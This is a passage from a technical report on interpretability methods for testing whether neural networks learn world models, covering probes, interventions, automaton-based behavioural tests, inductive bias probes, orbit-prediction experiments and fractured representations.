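On new pairs, 96 to 99 per cent of the models' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with another legal one. With a detour probability of 1 per cent, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and at 10 per cent it fell to 8 per cent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time with a detour probability of 50 per cent.

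The random-walk model is a false positive for this test, because a stricter test showed that it often treated one location as two. The Sokoban agent is a false negative, because it failed the wide zigzag levels at first but could solve them after the researchers strengthened some of its weights.

### Probes, interventions and weights

A probe's success is weak evidence without a control, because a flexible enough classifier can find patterns in almost anything. Researchers can train the same kind of probe on an untrained network, on the raw input or on shuffled labels, and measure how much better the original probe does.

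A linear probe identified the current intersection 91 per cent of the time in the Manhattan model trained on shortest routes, 92 per cent in the one trained on noisy routes and 99 per cent in the one trained on random walks. Its accuracy in an untrained transformer was 10 per cent. The probes therefore passed a sensible control, even in the two models that failed on detours.

A probe can also fail because the researcher describes the variable differently from the network. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, mention an example from Othello, a board game with black and white discs, where probes gave different results depending on whether they described the discs by colour or relative to the player whose turn it was. To see why, suppose a network stores *m*, which is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent,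 and *t*, which is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1. A linear probe can only add up weighted inputs, so it can't read the colour from *m* and *t*, even though together they determine it.

Interventions, which test whether behaviour depends on the variable, also need a control. The researcher predicts the effect, then compares the result with that of a random change of similar size. In the Sokoban experiments, random vectors sometimes redirected the agent too, so without this comparison a researcher could easily have mistaken a general disturbance for a change of plan. Backup mechanisms can cause false negatives. In Rangamani's recurrent network, removing any one of the six frequencies barely affected accuracy, even though the network depended on the frequencies together.

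A weight-level account is more demanding still, because it has to explain how the network computes the variable. Researchers work out a procedure from the weights, then test it by replacing parts of the network with it or by using it to predict the effect of changing a weight. But the researcher may supply something that the network lacks. Swaroop's idealised reconstructions could add when the networks themselves could not. The same method also failed on tanh networks that solved the task almost perfectly.

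### Histories that lead to the same state

Another approach infers a network's world model from its behaviour, without looking inside it. Richens and colleagues do this for agents with policy extraction. Vafa and colleagues developed a method for models that generate sequences, in environments that they could describe as a deterministic finite automaton, a system with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them.

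The method is based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem from formal language theory. In an automaton with no redundant states, any two states can be told apart by some sequence of moves that is legal from one and illegal from the other, though that sequence may be long. In one Connect Four example, two boards have the same legal next moves and it takes at least four moves to tell them apart, so checking only the next move would miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model whose next moves are right in every case has recovered the automaton completely, but a model that is right in nearly every case may be far from recovering it.

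The compression test checks whether a model treats two histories the same way when they lead to the same state. Suppose "east, north" and "north, east" lead to the same corner on trips with the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one history is legal after the other. The model passes for this pair if it allows the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the model gives each of its steps a probability above 1 per cent.

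The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states. The researchers find the shortest continuations that are legal after the first history but not after the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also allows only after the first history. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct. For example, if four continuations distinguish two corners, and the model makes two distinctions, one of them correct, its recall is 0.25 and its precision is 0.5. The model that gives every column in Connect Four the same probability has a recall of 0.

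The table shows the results for Manhattan. A perfect model would score 1 in every column.

| Routes in training | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
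| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model almost always distinguished different states, but it treated identical states differently in half the cases. It seems to have kept details of the route that no longer mattered.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not otherwise fit. Even so, the random-walk model's map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

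Training data made a similar difference in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two models from earlier work, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. Legal-move tests and probes had shown little difference between them. But the championship model did badly on compression and distinction, and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. The model trained on artificial games did well on both measures and played almost perfectly after such moves. Random walks and artificial games cover many situations that efficient routes and expert play avoid, which fits the earlier finding that coverage of combinations matters more than the amount of data.

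The researchers then gave language models simple puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but scored only 0.21 on compression. The highest compression score among the eight models was 0.53. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that language models too can be accurate without being consistent.

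Some of the low scores may be false negatives. An ideal model of shortest routes would rule out legal turns that lengthen the journey, which would lower its distinction score. With noisy routes, earlier turns contain information about the simulated traffic, so even an ideal predictor might reasonably treat two histories that end at the same corner differently. Neither possibility explains the shortest-route model's compression score well, since the shortest remaining route depends only on the current corner and the destination. The fixed threshold is also strict. If a model gives an illegal turn a probability of 1.1 per cent after one history and 0.9 per cent after another, the pair fails, though the two predictions hardly differ.

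Behavioural tests can produce false positives as well, since an agent with a complete table of stored choices would pass.

### Learning a related task

If a network has internalised a structure, it should learn a new task that shares the structure from few examples. The multitask networks of Driscoll and colleagues passed a test of this kind when they learned MemoryAnti with their recurrent weights frozen. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues turned the idea into a general method, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to choose when it extrapolates from a few examples.

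The researchers' simplest environment is a line with up to five positions. An agent starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. The histories "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2. The researchers assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each position, fine-tuned a trained model on a few labelled histories and recorded its answers for others. They repeated this with many sets of random labels. A model that has internalised positions should give both histories the same label in every run, whichever label that is, and should often give different labels to histories that lead to different positions. Both measures are necessary because a model that gives every history the same label would score perfectly on the first.

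On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for separating different positions. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. Before the fine-tuning, both models had always predicted legal moves. In Othello, a transformer trained on game sequences scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures, while one with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not given the trained model a bias towards the board.

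The Othello models seem to have recovered only enough of the board for their training task. Two different boards can have the same legal next moves, and the models tended to treat such boards as alike. When the researchers fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, many of the boards the models got wrong still had exactly the right legal moves. Across architectures, models with a stronger bias towards the board were also better at learning new tasks, such as deciding which player had more discs.

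Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained this with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999.

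The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. With 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, the model's predictions were poor. The team also fine-tuned it on force strengths from 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its answers. They did this for five random samples of systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the right law every time.

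The comparison may be slightly unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass has almost no effect on the planet's path, so the model could not easily infer it from the positions. Missing masses might explain some of the error, but they can't explain why three of the five formulas did not contain the distance.

Tests of this kind can also give the wrong answer. A network that had learned only ellipses could quickly learn to predict the length of a planet's year, which depends on the size of the ellipse. A researcher might take that as evidence that the network had learned Newton's law. Fine-tuning can also destroy the structure it is supposed to reveal. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built a network by hand to compute |x| with a single weight for the slope on both sides. When they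 trained it on a new slope too far from the old one, gradient descent broke the symmetry.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the transformer's failure in the orbit study to the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own symbol, so at the start of training the model had no information about which bins were close together. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained model's symbols for their coordinates, they got an R² of only 0.86. The model had learned positions imprecisely, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate forces.

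To find out what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on a single coordinate that swings back and forth. The remaining error followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues then used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training, so that the transformer learned to correct small errors instead of letting them grow. It predicted orbits well, but mostly encoded ellipses. Linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force.

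This changed when they limited the transformer to the two most recent positions. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (F/m)Δt²

Two positions and the force are therefore enough to calculate the next position. With only two positions, the transformer can't fit an ellipse as accurately as with 100, but it can compute the force from the current distance. The probes now recover the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the ellipse with an R² of only about 0.9.

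This explains the earlier failure but does not overturn it. The transformer predicted more accurately with 100 positions than with two, so training with an ordinary loss did not favour forces. An orbit has more than one stable regularity, and the transformer learned the one most useful for its task. By the earlier standard of spontaneity, the short context counts as help from the designers, because it assumes that only the recent past matters. The evidence also comes only from linear probes and from a simpler data set with a fixed sun. Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing the encoded force would change the predicted orbit.

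### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can also give the right output for every input and still be badly organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that draws a skull, which people bred on Picbreeder. The researchers kept the evolved network's layout, randomised its weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The evolved and retrained networks produce pictures that look identical, and because each input is a pixel's position, each picture shows a network's output for every input.

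The researchers found the difference by changing one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink, while the rest of the face stayed in order. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture with no recognisable pattern. The evolved network's hidden units had symmetrical patterns from the early layers onwards, while the trained network had no clear symmetry until the output, as though that network had learned the left and right halves separately.

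Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network encode one regularity, and entangled because changing one feature also changes unrelated ones. In this report's terms, a fractured network lacks reuse and an entangled one lacks modules. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, including in large models. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states in causal terms that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ under intervention.

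The evidence from large models is much weaker. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. It may have used separate procedures for different objects, or one procedure that some words disrupt. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues accept that it may have learned a single procedure for arithmetic, or may have seen enough examples to get the right answers with separate ones.

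One objection is that the trained network may be orderly in directions that don't line up with single units. This is a serious possibility because Saha and colleagues found separable tasks in networks whose individual units showed no separation. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports that networks with the same underlying features can look dissimilar because they pack them into units differently. Kumar and colleagues addressed the objection by examining the main directions of variation in the activations and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

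Another objection is that a network trained on one picture gains little by encoding symmetry, whereas one that had to draw thousands of skulls might save capacity by encoding it once. Kumar and colleagues suggest this experiment but did not run it. They also consider whether grokking could clean up a fractured network. The comparison with Picbreeder also changes several things at once, since people chose the evolved pictures, perhaps partly for their regularity, and the evolved networks started small and grew. Gradient descent itself may not cause the fracturing. Do and colleagues recovered some of the orderly features by choosing the right depth and connections, and more of them with an optimiser that reached a lower loss.

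Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, obtained more regular features with gradient descent by adding a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. The main network's loss rewards activations that are easy to reconstruct. On a butterfly from Picbreeder, the hidden units became visibly more regular. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with the second network and weight decay generalised in about one twelfth of the steps it needed with weight decay alone. That figure is the median over eight runs and counts only the transformer's own training steps. These results suggest that fracture is not inevitable and that regular activations can speed up generalisation, though the loss explicitly rewards regularity.

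Lehman and Stanley tested whether a network's internal organisation matters even when its output is right. They trained networks repeatedly on part of their inputs, first towards a variation of the original pattern and then back again, and measured how much the output for the other inputs deteriorated. Networks with unified representations forgot much less, as long as the variation was compatible with their organisation. Training ordinary networks to imitate such representations also reduced forgetting.

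The experiment says more about entanglement than about fracture. We can write |x| as

k₁ReLU(x) + k₂ReLU(−x)

with k₁ = k₂ = 1. This network is fractured, because each side has its own slope. But training on positive inputs changes only k₁, so the negative side stays intact and the network forgets nothing. It would fail a different test, which is whether a new slope learned on one side carries over to the other. Lehman and Stanley are also among the authors of the other two papers, so independent tests on larger networks would be useful.

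### Shortcuts to automata

A network that doesn't follow the expected steps may still have a general procedure. An automaton changes state once for each symbol it reads, so simulating it directly on 1,000 symbols takes 1,000 sequential steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but Liu, Ash and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that, in theory, transformers with few layers can represent any finite automaton. Vafa and colleagues' summary of the work adds that transformers trained on the correct states could also learn to do this.

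This is possible because a network can combine moves before it applies them. For a lamp with a switch, a direct simulation switches the lamp on or off once for each press, while a shortcut counts all the presses at once and checks whether the total is odd. The line with five positions has a similar shortcut. Because illegal moves never occur, the current position is always 1 plus the number of moves right minus the number of moves left.

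Some automata need a more general method than counting. Each symbol maps every state to a next state, and two such maps can be combined into one. A network can combine the maps for symbols 1 and 2, symbols 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time, and then keep combining the results in pairs until one map is left. Eight symbols take three rounds and 1,000 symbols take ten. The final map takes the starting state to the right final state without the network stepping through the states in between.

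This shortcut is an algorithm because it is exact, uses the automaton's rules, and works on sequences the network has never seen. But it behaves differently from a direct simulation in some tests. A probe for the state after every symbol might find nothing, and a network with only enough layers for ten rounds would fail on sequences longer than 1,024 symbols. Someone who expected one step per symbol would wrongly conclude from either result that the network had not learned an algorithm.

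The word "shortcut" is also used less favourably, for a pattern that happens to work on the training data. Kumar and colleagues cite an Othello model with a rule that applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and there were discs on B4 and C4. A large set of such rules may cover most games and still fail on a new one. To tell the two kinds of shortcut apart, we need to test cases where the pattern and the real rule give different answers.

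### When several explanations fit

To test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers map the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. They then change a variable, make the corresponding change to the activations, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can fit almost any algorithm to a network if this mapping is unrestricted.

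A lookup table shows how this can happen. Suppose a network adds two digits, *a* and *b*, by storing the number 10a + b and looking up the answer. Someone claims that it first works out whether *a* is odd or even. A flexible mapping can split the stored number into the parity of *a* and everything else. For 4 + 3, the stored number is 43. If we change "even" to "odd" and keep the rest, the mapping turns 43 into 53, and the table returns 8. This is what the proposed algorithm predicts, so the intervention succeeds even though only the mapping, and never the network, computed parity.

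Restricting the mapping reduces this problem. Saha and colleagues compare three increasingly flexible families: reorderings of the units, rotations, and invertible linear transformations with a limit on how unevenly they can stretch the activation space. The most restricted family that separates two tasks is some evidence of how the network arranges them. None of the three could split 43 in the way just described. But each restriction relies on an assumption about how networks encode information, and a network that encodes a variable non-linearly could fail the test while still using the variable.

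Méloux and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that several circuits may explain the same behaviour, even with a fixed mapping. For example, if any four of six frequencies were enough for modular addition, there would be 15 different four-frequency circuits, and a researcher who found one could easily mistake it for the whole mechanism. Different procedures can also compute the same logical function. To compute exclusive or, one procedure checks that at least one input is true but not both, while another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

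The training data may not determine which structure is correct. Lehman and Stanley note that |x| between −1 and 1 could also be one section of a repeating triangle wave. Both descriptions are simple and exact, and they differ only outside that range. A test on data from outside the range can distinguish them, but we first have to decide which continuation counts as correct.

Richens and colleagues also worry that interventional tests may presuppose the world model they are meant to find. To predict what an agent will do after we change the box position it encodes, we have to assume that it uses that position together with the rules for pushing. If it then behaves unexpectedly, it may have no world model, or one that differs from ours. Extracting transition probabilities from the agent's choices avoids this assumption, but requires assuming that the agent is competent.

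Evidence is strongest when tests with different weaknesses agree. The lookup table that adds digits passes an intervention with a flexible mapping, but would fail on any pair missing from the table. The shortest-route model passes accuracy tests and probes but fails on detours. An explanation is also more convincing if it predicts the result of an experiment that wasn't used to find it. For example, long routes fade in the Sokoban network, which suggested that stronger weights would let it solve wider levels.

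### The main examples compared

The table applies these tests to four of the main examples. "Not faced" means that the main studies did not run such a test.

| Test | Modular addition | Multitask networks | Sokoban planning | Language-model primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Passed | Passed on the trained tasks | Passed on new levels of the training size, though not all of them | Mostly not faced; the main measures describe the approach, not the quality of the solution |
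| Longer or altered inputs | Not faced; the set of symbols is closed | Not faced | Mixed: plans adapt to extra boxes and new walls, but long routes fade | Not faced |
| Probes with controls | Direct fits instead of probes; most hidden units follow the predicted waves | Analysis of fixed points instead of probes | Passed; much better than probes of the board | Labelled clusters instead of probes |
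| Interventions with predicted effects | Passed | Passed for shared motifs; failed for reuse in the double-addition networks | Passed on simple levels, weaker on hard ones | Mixed: some vectors do more than promote words, others may not |
| Account in terms of weights | Passed in small networks | Partial | Largely passed | Not faced |
| Extraction from behaviour | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced |
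| Learning a related task | Not faced | Passed, with only the new rule input trained | Not faced | Not faced; added vectors transferred between tasks, but without new learning |
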